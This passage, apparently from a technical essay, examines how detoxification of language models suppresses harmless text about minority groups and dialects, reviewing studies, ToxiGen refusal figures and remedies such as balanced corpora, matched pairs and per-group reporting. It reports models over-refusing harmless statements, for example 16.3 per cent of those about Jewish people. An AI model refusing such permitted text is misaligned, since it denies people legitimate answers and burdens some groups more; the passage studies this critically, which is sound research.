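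*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version. On questions in African American English, the uncensored version's explanations scored 11 per cent higher for reading ease, and the paper infers that safeguards may make a model less likely to adjust its style to the dialect. But reading ease is a poor measure of whether a model can write in a dialect. If the uncensored version's explanations were also easier to read on Standard English questions, the gap between the dialects may not have changed.

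So the biases that caused the effect in 2021 are still common, and some chat models refuse harmless text about minorities. It is still unknown how much detoxification contributes to these refusals.

### Remedies and their evidence

The obvious remedy for a skewed corpus is to add harmless sentences with the affected word. In the example at the start, 532 more harmless sentences with "gay" would bring its share among harmless sentences up to 6 per cent, the same as among toxic ones:

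$$\frac{40 + 532}{9{,}000 + 532} \approx 0.06$$

The word would then no longer predict the label. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this indirectly. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also learned to react to harmless cues in those requests, and training that accounted for these cues better balanced resisting attacks with answering harmless questions. That experiment concerned refusals in general, not minority groups.

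The added harmless sentences also need to resemble the toxic ones in style. If they all came from an encyclopedia, "gay" could still predict toxicity in informal text. Adding sentences suits single words better than dialects, which differ from standard English in many ways at once.

Better labels may help more with dialects. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect. This is good evidence about labels, but it doesn't show how much better labels would improve a detoxified model. Xu and colleagues suggest improving annotation and using training methods that compensate for biased data, but they tested neither and consider existing methods of this kind far from perfect.

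Matched pairs address the problem more directly. If a toxic and a harmless sentence both mention gay people, the effect of that mention largely cancels when a steering method subtracts one from the other. ToxiGen is matched more loosely, with about 125,000 harmless and 126,000 toxic statements about the same 13 groups. *CausalDetox* reduced toxicity using closer pairs, toxic and polite paraphrases of the same sentence, but its toxicity scores don't measure whether the pairs also protected harmless language.

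Pairs of toxic and harmless sentences can introduce a bias of their own. If an annotator rewrites an insult in African American English as a polite sentence in standard English, the two also differ in dialect, and a method that removes the difference between them may remove the dialect too. The harmless version should therefore keep everything except the abuse.

Reporting results by group reveals differences that an average hides. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 per cent of ToxiGen's harmless statements overall, but 16.3 per cent of those about Jewish people. Harmless and toxic prompts need separate figures as well. Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of harmless prompts and 90 per cent of toxic ones, whatever the group. If 30 per cent of the prompts about one group are toxic and 60 per cent of those about another, the overall refusal rates are 34 and 58 per cent, solely because the mix of prompts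 differs.

Refusals of harmless text are also easier to measure than toxicity. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models to judge Llama 3.1 8B's responses. The two models' estimates of how often it refused harmless ToxiGen statements were close, at 8.6 and 8.7 per cent, but their estimates of how often it gave harmful answers to toxic prompts differed tenfold, at 0.11 and 1.12 per cent.

### Harmless text from every test corpus

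A test across corpora usually measures whether a method still reduces toxicity on the new corpus. It also needs harmless text from that corpus, because a different definition of toxic changes what counts as harmless. Friendly swearing is harmless under the DGHS definition, but a method built from ParaDetox may suppress it. A method built from DGHS may suppress the names of groups, which appear throughout ToxiGen's harmless half.

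The version of DExperts that Lu and colleagues built with DGHS may be particularly prone to suppressing harmless mentions of groups. Its toxic model was trained only on hate speech about groups, so it probably gives their names a higher probability than the base model does, and DExperts then makes those names less likely. The low toxicity on ToxiGen prompts could partly result from the model mentioning those groups less often.

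Two detoxification vectors can have a transfer ratio of 1 and still differ in how much they damage harmless language. Suppose a vector built from the test corpus and one built from another corpus both halve toxicity. On the test corpus's harmless sentences, the first raises perplexity from 20 to 22, while the second raises it from 20 to 45. The loss per token rises by $\ln(22/20) \approx 0.10$ with the first vector and $\ln(45/20) \approx 0.81$ with the second. Perplexity on Wikipedia might still be the same for both.
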